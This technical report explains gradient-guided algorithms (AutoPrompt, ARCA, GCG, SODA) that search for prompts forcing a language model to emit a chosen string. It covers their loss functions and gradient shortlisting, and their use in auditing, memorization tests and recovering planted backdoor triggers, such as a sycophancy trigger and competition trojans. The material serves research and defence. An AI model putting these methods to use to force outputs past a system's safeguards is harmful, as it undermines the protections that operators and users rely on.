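# Gradient-guided search for prompts that force a language model to output a chosen string

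## Forcing a target completion: the problem and the terms

Usually, someone writes a prompt and a language model continues it. Researchers can also choose the exact continuation first, then search for a prompt that makes the model produce it. If they have the model's weights on their own machine, they can use gradients to guide the search. This report mainly covers four algorithms that do this: AutoPrompt, ARCA, GCG and PEZ.

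*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example. The team searched for prompts that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, would complete with the name of each of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. For "Rick Scott", the search returned the prompt "Florida governor". Scott was governor of Florida before he became a senator, so the completion is out of date. Other prompts revealed mistakes. For example, GPT-2 completes "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy", who is a senator from Louisiana. The team supplied only the names, so nobody had to suspect either association beforehand.

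### The task

In this report, forcing means finding a prompt *x* that makes a model *f* output exactly the target string *o*, so that *f*(*x*) = *o*. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the same task string elicitation in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*.

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. Each token can be represented as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model converts this vector into a much shorter list of numbers, the token's embedding (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest), and does all its further arithmetic on embeddings. It outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next.

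To get text out of these probabilities one needs a rule for choosing. Greedy decoding is the simplest: take the most probable token, append it to the text, run the model again on the longer text, and repeat. If the prompt *x* is followed by output tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on up to *o*ₙ, then at each step

*o*ᵢ = the token *v* with the largest *p*(*v* | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁).

Greedy decoding has no randomness, so a prompt always yields the same output and *f* is a proper function. A prompt succeeds when the greedy output is an exact match, meaning it equals the target string token for token. Checking a candidate takes only one short generation, however long the search for it took. Researchers use greedy decoding for convenience, but most deployed systems pick the next token partly at random. In those systems, a forcing prompt makes each token of the target the most likely next token at its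 step, but doesn't guarantee that the target appears.

A capable model will often output a string if the prompt contains the string and an instruction to repeat it, and some of Li and colleagues' automated searches settled on this trivial solution. To prevent it, Jones and colleagues forbid any token to appear in both prompt and target, and they also ban near-copies. When capitals and spaces are ignored, a prompt token of more than three letters may not match the start of a target token or begin with all but the last letter of one. So the search that found the prompt "Florida governor" for the target "Rick Scott" could not use either name or a variant of either.

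A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Someone who has them has white-box access and can calculate gradients. Here, a gradient is a list of how fast a score would rise or fall if each number in the prompt's embeddings were changed slightly. The score measures how improbable the target string is after the prompt. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Someone who can only send text to the model and read its replies can't calculate gradients, so they can't run any of the four algorithms in its standard form.

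### Why nobody tries every prompt

With 50,257 tokens to choose from at each position, there are 50,257 prompts of one token and about 2.5 billion of two. A patient laboratory could probably get through the two-token prompts on a small model. Three tokens give 127 trillion, and eight tokens give

50,257⁸ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷.

A machine that tested a billion prompts a second would need about 10²¹ years to try every eight-token GPT-2 prompt. Newer models have larger vocabularies, which makes the search longer. Qwen-2.5, a family of Chinese open models, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so it has roughly 7,000 times as many possible eight-token prompts as GPT-2. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) consider brute force impractical for anything longer than a single token.

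A smaller search could start from a random eight-token prompt and find the single token replacement that improves it most. That still means testing 8 × 50,256 candidates, a little over 400,000 runs of the model for one improvement, and the search needs many improvements. Jones and colleagues say the computation needed to test the whole vocabulary at even one position may be prohibitive.

Gradients help because one forward and one backward pass are enough to roughly estimate the effect of each of the 400,000 replacements. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes what happens when an embedding moves by a tiny amount, but a prompt can only contain whole tokens. Replacing "governor" means jumping to another token's embedding, which may be far away. Much of the difference between the algorithms is in how they handle that jump.

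### Who looks for such prompts

Auditors want to know whether a model can produce a given output. Any prompt that forces the output proves that it can. Jones and colleagues had in mind behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary testing, or too odd for a person to think of trying. They saw two problems with leaving the model unchanged and filtering its outputs in use. Filters also block harmless text, and a model giving instructions to a moving car or robot may not have the option of producing no output. A failed search is much less informative than a successful one, because the prompt may not exist or the algorithm may have missed it.

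Researchers who measure memorization want a short prompt. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) count a passage from the training data as memorized if some prompt with fewer tokens than the passage makes the model output it exactly. Their reasoning is that if a five-token prompt produces a fifty-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the weights, because the prompt is too short to contain it. The definition also excludes prompts that quote the whole passage, since they are at least as long as the passage, so it doesn't need to ban shared tokens. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to Harry Potter text to check whether a model can still be prompted to reproduce the books after the researchers tried to remove them.

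Schwarzschild and colleagues used GCG for the search, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it. The algorithm works the same way regardless of why someone wants the target string.

A third group searches for planted triggers. Whoever trains or fine-tunes a model can teach it to misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a mild example in which a small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" it agrees with whatever the user suggested. An investigator who knows the bad behaviour and has the weights wants to recover the planted phrase itself, not just any prompt that produces the behaviour.

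### Forcing and reconstruction

Forcing means finding any prompt *x*′ that makes the model output the target string *o* (*f*(*x*′) = *o*). If someone originally got *o* by running the model on a prompt *x*, reconstruction means finding *x* itself. Every successful reconstruction is also a case of forcing, but a prompt found by forcing is usually not the original.

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ times as many eight-token prompts as three-token outputs, so on average that many prompts share each output. The number varies widely between outputs, and some may have no prompt at all, but a search that stops at the first success will probably find a prompt other than the original.

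The clearest measurement comes from a 2023 competition described in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024). The organizers fine-tuned a model to give 100 target strings, each in response to any of ten planted triggers. Contestants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the model's output under the submitted prompts matched the targets. The winning team's version of GCG scored 0.987. The same entry scored 0.167 on a second measure, how closely the submitted prompts resembled the planted triggers. Sentences drawn at random from text in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because some wording overlaps by chance. The winners had therefore nearly solved forcing but made no visible progress on reconstruction.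 In the practice round, a search started from a planted trigger could easily find a prompt that scored better by the search's own measure, so a good score did not show that the search had found a planted trigger.

Forcing a target completion is difficult partly because plain text carries little information about the prompt that produced it. Skapars and colleagues tested this on a very small model trained on children's stories, using random prompts of one to three tokens and their search algorithm, SODA. It recovered 16.7% of the prompts from 100 tokens of output text, and 99.9% from the model's scores for all 50,257 candidate tokens at a single output position. The scores carry more information because almost every prompt produces a different full set of them, even though many prompts produce the same top-scoring token.

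Published success rates are hard to compare without checking which goal each one refers to. Jones and colleagues report that ARCA found a prompt that made GPT-2 output a senator's name in 72% of runs, averaged over prompt lengths. Skapars and colleagues report 1.6% for ARCA when it was given 25 tokens of output text and had to recover the original random prompt of up to ten tokens. The models and targets also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the goal, but most of it probably comes from that change. A reader who saw only the second figure would badly underrate ARCA's ability to find prompts that force a chosen output.

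The distinction matters in disputes over what a model wrote. Skapars and colleagues raise the case of someone who falsely attributes a harmful text to a company's model. A forcing prompt found afterwards would show that the model can produce the text, but not that it had ever done so.

SODA did, however, recover six planted triggers from a public test model, each in under 1,000 steps. Six is a small number, but these were the exact phrases used in training, not substitutes that happened to work.

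### Where the methods came from

This line of work begins with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used one gradient to estimate which single-letter change would most mislead a text classifier. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to short token sequences that work on any input. They judged it impossible to make a generator produce one specific text regardless of the input, so they aimed for texts with similar content. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) adapted that search in *AUTOPROMPT* to draw facts out of fill-in-the-blank models. In early 2023, Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced PEZ in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* for image generation and text classification, and Jones and colleagues built ARCA for auditing. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July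 2023. It is a close relative of AutoPrompt, as *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) points out. By June 2026 there were enough of these methods to justify *TROPT* (2026), an open-source toolbox that treats all such searches as one problem and lets users combine any optimizer with any compatible model and objective.

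## Scoring a prompt by how close it comes to the target

Scoring a prompt 1 if the model's output exactly matches the target and 0 otherwise gives a search almost nothing to work with. If the target is "Rick Scott", a prompt that produces "Rick Perry" and one that produces a row of commas both get 0, although the first is closer. Prompts that score 1 are so rare that a search starting from random tokens would get 0 for every change it tried. Counting the matching tokens is only slightly better, because the count stays the same until a whole output token changes.

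Jones and colleagues point out that greedy decoding makes the condition *f*(*x*) = *o*, that prompt *x* produces the target output *o*, impossible to differentiate. A small change to an embedding shifts the probabilities slightly but usually leaves the same token most likely. The output then stays the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. When the output does change, it jumps from one token to another. The probabilities change smoothly, so searches use them to score prompts instead.

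### The target loss

The probability that the model gives to the whole target string is the product of the probabilities of its *n* tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *p*(*o* | *x*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 1 to *n*.

The target loss is this quantity with the sign reversed, *L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*o* | *x*), so lower is better, and a loss of 0 would mean the model was certain to write the target. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A target token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 nats, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

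Each term takes the earlier target tokens as given. To score "Scott", the model reads the prompt followed by "Rick", even if it would have written something else there. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It keeps the later terms meaningful when the model would get an early token wrong, and it takes little compute. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes, for memorized text, that a single forward pass gives the probability of the entire string without generating anything.

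The same pass also shows whether the prompt succeeds. If every target token is the most probable one given the prompt and the target tokens before it, greedy decoding will produce the whole target, because each token is generated in the same context in which it was scored. Otherwise, the output diverges from the target at the first token that isn't the most probable.

### When a low loss guarantees a match

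Jones and colleagues observe that a string probability of at least 0.5 guarantees an exact match. The string's probability is a product of token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so if the product is at least 0.5, every token's probability must be at least 0.5 too. A token with a probability above 0.5 is more probable than any alternative. (At exactly 0.5 a tie is possible, but this hardly matters in practice.) A loss below log 2, or about 0.69 nats, therefore guarantees success.

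The guarantee gets harder to use as the target gets longer. For a fifty-token target, the tokens would need an average probability of about 0.986. Jones and colleagues found that matches were frequent at much lower string probabilities. Greedy decoding only requires each target token to be more probable than any other token, which can happen at probabilities far below one half. If all fifty tokens have probability 0.60, greedy decoding always produces the target, yet the string probability is about 8 in a trillion. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also warns that a greedy output can have a vanishingly small total probability.

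### How the loss can mislead

Above 0.69 nats, a lower loss does not always mean a better prompt. For example, suppose two prompts are scored on a ten-token target. With prompt A, nine of the target tokens have probability 0.99 and the tenth has 0.30, while another token has 0.60 in that position. The loss is 9 × 0.01 + 1.20 = 1.29, and the output is wrong. With prompt B, all ten target tokens have probability 0.60. The loss is higher, at 10 × 0.51 = 5.11, but the output matches the target exactly.

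That comparison is a little artificial, because a search that had found B would stop there. But the same problem can slow a search that hasn't succeeded yet. Suppose nine of the target tokens have probability 0.70 and the tenth has 0.30, again behind a rival at 0.60. Raising the nine to 0.90 lowers the loss by 2.26 nats but leaves the output wrong. Raising the tenth to 0.50, ahead of its rival, produces the target but lowers the loss by only 0.51 nats. A search that used the loss to choose between these changes would pick the first.

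Real models produce cases like prompt A. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and took the next 50 as the target. The first 36 target tokens were each the model's top choice, and the 37th was its second choice. The remaining 13 would all have been top choices if the model had produced the 37th, but greedy decoding chose a different token there and diverged from the passage. When the team instead sampled each token from the model's 40 most probable, the model had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole target, so a user would need about six attempts on average. The greedy output was less probable overall than the target.

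Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a more extreme mismatch between the score and the output. They minimized the target loss over one free vector placed in front of the text, which is much easier to adjust than a prompt made of real tokens. On three Llama models, about 99% of the target tokens were predicted correctly under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens. Under greedy decoding, the models reproduced less than half a percent of the text. Nearly all the teacher-forcing errors were at the first two tokens, so under greedy decoding the models started wrong and continued a different text. The team then kept the same loss but lengthened the target gradually, adding the next token only when all the tokens so far were right. With that schedule, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly from a single vector.

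### Giving more weight to the weakest token

Another remedy is to give the least likely target token more weight in the score. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) did this for GCG in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their team won one track of that contest to find planted triggers. They argued that the positions where the model might go "off the rails" matter more than the rest, and considered minimizing the loss of the least likely token alone. They settled on a softer version based on mellowmax, a function that Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*.

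Write ℓᵢ for the loss of the *i*th target token, −log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁). Then

mm(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) = (1/ω) · log[ (1/*n*) · Σᵢ exp(ω ℓᵢ) ].

The researcher chooses the number ω. As ω approaches 0, mellowmax becomes the plain average of the token losses, which ranks prompts exactly as the target loss does. As ω grows, it approaches the largest single token loss. In between, Asadi and Littman's formula for the derivative shows how much each token counts:

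weight of token *i* = exp(ω ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ω ℓⱼ).

The choice of ω can change which prompt scores better. For prompt A, the weak token gets 27% of the weight at ω = 1 and 98% at ω = 5. At ω = 1, mellowmax still ranks the failing prompt A ahead of the successful prompt B, and the order reverses only when ω is above about 3.

When a reader asked for data, the team ran a quick test with 80 target strings. For each objective, they ran GCG from four different seeds per string and stopped every run after 50 iterations, for a total of 320 runs. GCG forced the target in fewer than one in eight runs with the ordinary loss and in more than one in five with mellowmax. The difference is probably not due to chance.

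The team gave two reasons to doubt the result. The contest organizers had trained the model to resist GCG with the ordinary loss, so any unusual objective might have done better, whatever its merits. The task may also have been just hard enough to make a modest improvement look large. The team recalled gains on a Llama-2 model with different training as well, but gave no figures. Runs were also capped at 50 iterations, so the comparison tested speed, and the ordinary loss might have caught up in longer runs.

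### Measuring the gap to the top token

Mellowmax finds the token with the lowest probability, which is not always the one that causes the failure. A target token at 0.30 is safe if its best rival has 0.20, and a token at 0.45 fails if a rival has 0.50. Skapars and colleagues use an objective for their SODA algorithm that includes the rival directly. At each position it subtracts the target token's probability from that of the most probable token, and it adds up the differences:

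*G*(*x*) = Σᵢ [ max over *v* of *p*(*v* | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁) − *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ₋₁) ].

A position where the target token already ranks first contributes nothing. The total is therefore zero if the prompt gives an exact match and, barring ties, only if it does. The target loss has no value that separates exact matches from other prompts in this way. The table compares the scores for the two example prompts, and lower is better for losses, mellowmax values and gaps.

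| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Target tokens | nine at 0.99, one at 0.30 | ten at 0.60 |
| String probability | 0.27 | 0.006 |
| Target loss | 1.29 | 5.11 |
| Mellowmax, ω = 1 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Mellowmax, ω = 5 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Probability gap | 0.30 | 0 |
| Greedy output | wrong | exact match |

A gap of zero settles forcing but not reconstruction, since every prompt with the same greedy output scores zero.

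The gap also has weaknesses early in a search, when the target token is usually very improbable. Raising its probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten million lowers the target loss by 2.3 nats but changes the gap by less than a ten-millionth. A search can also shrink the gap by lowering the top token's probability without raising the target's. If the top token falls from 0.90 to 0.30 while the target stays at 0.001, the gap shrinks by two thirds, but the target may rank no higher. Skapars and colleagues used the same objective for every algorithm they compared, so their comparison doesn't show how much the gap contributed.

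For a single-token target, *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a version that avoids some of these problems. It subtracts the logit of the most likely alternative from the target's logit, where logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it still responds when the target is very improbable. It also keeps rising after the target becomes the most likely token, whereas the probability gap stops at zero.

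It helps if the target wins by a clear margin, because a match that barely holds on one machine may fail on another. Straznickas and colleagues forced 100% of the target strings on their own system, but the organizers' re-run gave 97% and 98%. They traced the difference to 16-bit arithmetic and the number of prompts processed together. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, documents a larger discrepancy. When Llama 3.1 8B generated 256 tokens greedily for several prompts of unequal length at once, the standard code gave the same text as running each prompt alone only 19% of the time. Corrected code raised that to 71%.

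### Adding a penalty for unnatural prompts

None of these scores depends on whether the prompt reads like language, and Jones and colleagues found that prompts from the bare search were often gibberish. A researcher who wants more natural ones can add a fluency penalty, which measures how improbable the model finds the prompt itself. For a prompt of *m* tokens,

*F*(*x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), for *i* = 2 to *m*,

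and the search then minimizes *L*(*x*) + λ*F*(*x*). The sum begins at the second token because the first has nothing before it. The model reads the prompt in order to score the target anyway, so the penalty needs no extra pass.

Skapars and colleagues use the sum as written. Jones and colleagues divide it by *m* − 1 so that the penalty doesn't grow with prompt length, and try weights λ of 0, 0.5 and 1. If λ is large enough, a fluent sentence that misses the target scores better than an awkward prompt that hits it. The penalty also removes the convenient zero of the gap objective, since even the original prompt now has a positive score.

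### When the prompt changes on being written out

All the scores so far apply to a sequence of tokens, but people send text. Usually many token sequences spell the same text, and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always picks the same one, called the canonical tokenization. A search that swaps tokens freely can end on a different one. In an example from *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), the search finds the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer cuts "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". If someone pastes that prompt into a chat window, the model receives a sequence that the search never scored.

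Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured how much such a change can matter. They took twenty canonically tokenized sentences, split one token into two at each of 526 possible places, and recorded the loss of a fixed continuation on OLMo-2-7B. The median change was a small rise of 0.11 nats, and 39.2% of the splits lowered the loss. The worst split raised it by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less probable. Retokenizing a found prompt makes the opposite change, from an unusual tokenization to the canonical one, but it is probably more harmful than splitting a token in an ordinary sentence because the search has fitted the prompt to one exact sequence of tokens.

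The usual safeguard is to turn each candidate into text and back, and to discard it if the tokens change. *AdversariaLLM* shows that this check can miss cases when it covers only the found tokens. In many setups, those tokens sit between pieces of fixed text, and a token at the edge can merge with its neighbour. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, checking the full text caught 2% more sequences that no text can produce. These sequences appeared in 94% of the runs and sometimes made up as much as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check.

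*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* instead retokenizes every candidate before scoring it, so every scored prompt is one a person could type. Adding this step left the search's success rate about the same. An auditor with the weights can skip this step and feed the tokens in directly. A match found that way is still true of the model, but users may never encounter it.

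## Using gradients to shortlist replacement tokens

AutoPrompt, ARCA and GCG all avoid running the model on every possible replacement token. They use a gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement, shortlist the tokens with the best estimates, and run the model only on candidates from the shortlist.

### Estimating every replacement at once

Pick one position in the prompt and leave the other tokens alone. The token there has an embedding *e*, and the model can compute a loss *L*(*e*) for any vector in that place, even one that belongs to no token. The backward pass gives the gradient *g* at that position, with one entry for each number in the embedding. If a token with embedding *e*′ replaces the old one, the first-order approximation of the change in loss is

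*L*(*e*′) − *L*(*e*) ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*.

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula would be exact if the loss had the same slope everywhere as it has at *e*. A negative result predicts that the replacement will lower the loss.

The term *e* · *g* is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates only requires *e*′ · *g*. If *E* is the matrix of all token embeddings, with one row per token, the product *E g* contains the scores of the whole vocabulary. Shin and colleagues point out that this takes as many multiplications as the model's last step, which scores every token as a possible next token. The backward pass gives a separate *g* for each position in the prompt, so scoring candidates at every position needs a larger multiplication but no extra passes.

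### HotFlip and the one-hot gradient

The idea comes from HotFlip, in which Ebrahimi and colleagues represented each letter of a text classifier's input as a one-hot vector. Replacing letter *a* with letter *b* adds −1 at entry *a* and +1 at entry *b*, so the estimated change in the loss is its derivative at entry *b* minus its derivative at entry *a*. HotFlip looked for the largest increase in the loss, whereas a search for a target string looks for the largest decrease. In one HotFlip example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P switched the classifier's label for a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World" (57%) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

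The one-hot version and the embedding version give the same numbers. As Skapars and colleagues set out, a model gets a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector *h* by the embedding matrix. With one row per token, that is *e* = *E*ᵀ*h*. The chain rule then gives, for any token *v*,

∂*L*/∂*h*ᵥ = *e*ᵥ · *g*.

So the one-hot gradient is the list of scores *E g*, and the difference between two of its entries is (*e*_b − *e*_a) · *g*, as before. Descriptions of GCG usually mention the one-hot gradient, and Shin and colleagues use the embedding gradient for AutoPrompt, but the two give identical rankings. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists the switch to embedding gradients among AutoPrompt's improvements on HotFlip, but the switch can't have improved anything by itself. AutoPrompt's advance in that comparison is that it tests several candidates.

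HotFlip relies on gradient estimates to choose changes, rather than running the classifier on every possible letter. Its search keeps the ten most promising sequences of changes, recomputes the gradient after each change, and ranks each sequence by the sum of its estimated effects. With at most 10% of the characters changed, HotFlip made the 2017 classifier mislabel more than 90% of the news items, and random letter changes did much worse. Relying on the estimates is riskier with tokens and large language models.

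### A worked example

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The current token is at *e* = (1, 0), and the gradient there is *g* = (0.5, −2). Increasing the first number raises the loss a little, and increasing the second lowers it quickly. There are two candidates, token A at (0, 1) and token B at (2, 0.5). The estimated changes are

A: (−1)(0.5) + (1)(−2) = −2.5

B: (1)(0.5) + (0.5)(−2) = −0.5.

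A's estimated improvement is five times B's. Suppose that running the model with each token in place shows true changes of −0.3 for A and −0.9 for B.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| Move from (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Estimated change in loss | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| True change in loss | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Both tokens help, but B helps three times as much. A search that relied on the estimate alone would choose A. If the search shortlisted both tokens, it would run the model once with each and choose B. If it shortlisted only one, the search would never test B.

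### Testing the shortlist

AutoPrompt ranks the vocabulary by the estimate, runs the model on the *k* best tokens, and keeps the one with the best true score. Shin and colleagues tried *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 in their sentiment experiments. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* describes the same two stages in GCG, which makes a shortlist for each position in the prompt. Jones and colleagues kept both stages in ARCA but averaged gradients taken at several random tokens.

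Because the search compares candidates by their true loss, a bad gradient estimate can waste runs on poor tokens and leave good ones off the shortlist, but it can't cause a worse prompt to be ranked above a better one. The gradient can therefore help even when its estimates are rough. As a hypothetical example, suppose one replacement in 1,000 is a real improvement. Testing 256 random tokens then has a 23% chance of finding at least one. If the gradient raises the share of improvements on the shortlist to one in 100, the chance rises to 92%, even though 99% of the tokens on the list still don't improve the prompt.

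*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also uses gradients to propose tokens and forward passes to test them, but its goal is to reconstruct a text from the internal vectors a model computed while processing it. At each position, the method adjusts a free vector over many gradient steps, rather than relying on a single gradient, and then finds the nearest real tokens. It tests these in order of distance, with one forward pass each, until one reproduces the recorded vector closely enough.

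### Why the estimate goes wrong

Because a new token's embedding may be far from the old one, the estimate can be badly wrong. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the error for any such estimate. With δ = *e*′ − *e* for the jump,

true change − estimated change = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder.

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the embedding moves. The first term grows with the square of the distance, so doubling a jump's length without changing its direction quadruples this term. The remainder can grow with the cube of the distance. In the worked example, the error was +2.2 for token A, which was the longer jump, and −0.4 for token B.

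Zhang and Wang studied attribution patching, which uses the same approximation inside a network to estimate what would happen to the output if one component, such as an attention head, had the activation it has on a different input. Activation patching measures this effect exactly by substituting the activation and running the rest of the model. Zhang and Wang found that most of the approximation's error came from how the rest of the network responded, and little from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A prompt token's embedding passes through every layer of the network, so the same kind of error could easily arise when estimating the effect of replacing a token.

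Attention is one likely source of error in the gradient's estimates. It brings information from earlier tokens to a later position, using weights that add up to 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score behind it rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of 6.9, which would bring the weight to about 0.5, but the first-order approximation predicts only about 0.008. A replacement token that later positions would attend to strongly can therefore get a poor estimate because its position currently receives little attention. This may matter less often than the example suggests. In the same paper, 90% of the effect of swapping in whole internal states from another input remained when the attention weights were frozen.

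The gradient is computed for the current prompt, and replacing one token can change how much another replacement helps. For example, adding "governor" may barely raise the probability of the target "Rick Scott" after "Kansas" but raise it a lot after "Florida". Adding up the estimates for two positions ignores this interaction, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient after each replacement.

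Zhang and Wang corrected the estimate for curvature, using one forward and two backward passes per correction. On one task with the model Gemma-2-2B, this cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. On another, with Pythia-410M, the jumps were too long for the correction, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting each jump into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18% but took five times as much computation. The correction helps little with replacing tokens because each candidate is a different jump and needs its own correction. A single forward pass with the candidate in place gives the exact loss with less computation.

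### How much the gradient helps

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) found that, in its setting, a gradient ranking of the whole vocabulary agreed with the true ranking only marginally better than a random ranking did. The gradient can still be better than random choice for shortlisting tokens, because it only has to put more good tokens near the top than chance would.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) give the most direct evidence on that point in *ADAPT*. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen latent, a direction inside the model Gemma 2 2B that responds to some feature of the text. The search works the same way as one for a target string, with the latent's activation in place of the target loss. For 50 latents, they took prompts that GCG had visited and generated new replacement tokens for them. Half came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient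 ranked highest, and half from the model's own predictions of likely text. They recorded which replacements improved the prompt.

Within the top 1,024, a token's rank hardly affected whether it was an improvement. The token ranked 900th was nearly as likely to help as the token ranked 10th, although the highest ranks had a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the team sampled tokens uniformly from Gemma 2's whole vocabulary of about 256,000, the better-ranked part did contain more of the improvements. The top 1,024 are less than half a percent of that vocabulary, so they could still be better than the rest even though rank made little difference among them.

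These results fit the finding of Wang and colleagues. The gradient seems to rank most tokens poorly, but it puts some unusually good ones near the top. If the same holds for target strings, sampling at random from a long shortlist makes more sense than working through a short one strictly in order.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that, among the replacements that came from the model's own predictions, many improvements had some of the worst gradient ranks of all. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens, which no reasonable gradient-based shortlist would include, however many times the search was run. For this reason, their own algorithm draws candidates from both gradients and the model's predictions. In the same experiments, GCG reached a higher activation than a beam search without gradients on 56.4% of 486 latents. GCG did better on latents in the early layers, and the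 beam search was slightly ahead in the last ones. Although the two methods differ in more than their use of gradients, such a small advantage suggests that gradients are useful but not essential.

If long jumps are the problem, restricting the search to short ones should help. Wu and colleagues tried this in GlitchMiner, which looks for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model can't repeat when asked. Their search looks for tokens that leave the model very uncertain about what comes next. It applies the first-order approximation only to the 32 nearest neighbours of the current token, tests the eight with the best estimates, and moves to the best of those. Across the models they tested, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses when the neighbourhood was larger, and far fewer when there was no restriction.

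Wu and colleagues conclude that the approximation gets worse with distance. That is probably true, but their experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. They also report an earlier finding that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space, so a search that stays close to the last glitch token would find more of them even if its estimates were no better. A search for a target string has no such cluster to stay in, and with only 32 neighbours to choose from, it might need many steps to reach useful tokens.

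Work on attribution patching offers more precise measurements, although the method replaces internal activations rather than tokens. Zhang and Wang compared estimated and true effects for 14 combinations of model and task. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token, which is the negative of the target loss for a one-token target. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. Rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. One attention head in GPT-2 had the 7th-largest true effect but ranked 27th by the estimate, so a shortlist would have needed at least 27 components to include it.

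Sometimes a gradient shortlist works very well. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used the gradient to choose which neurons to test in Gemma-2-9B. They ran about 256 exact tests in each layer they studied, out of 14,336 neurons, and testing those with the largest estimated effects found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Changing one neuron is a much smaller intervention than replacing a whole token embedding, which may be why the estimates were more accurate than they are for tokens.

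Zhang and colleagues also found that many of the errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They tested a small sample, took the median error, and added it to all the untested estimates, which lowered the average error by 17% to 26% on that model. This would not improve a token shortlist, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves their order unchanged. A correction specific to each token might help. On some tasks, they found that a component with a bad estimate on one prompt tended to have a similar error on the next, and the punctuation tokens in *ADAPT* may be another example of this.

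The gradient's reliability also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. In π0.5, one type of change had the largest positive estimate but a negative true effect. Someone starting a search on an unfamiliar model can check this with little compute by testing a few hundred shortlisted tokens and a few hundred random ones on the same prompt. If the shortlisted tokens don't lower the loss more often, or by more, the backward pass isn't helping the search.

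## AutoPrompt and GCG: changing one prompt token at a time

AutoPrompt and GCG are both coordinate searches, meaning that they repeatedly change one prompt token while keeping the others fixed. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks a position before it tests any tokens from its shortlist, while GCG tests changes at many positions and keeps the change that gives the best result.

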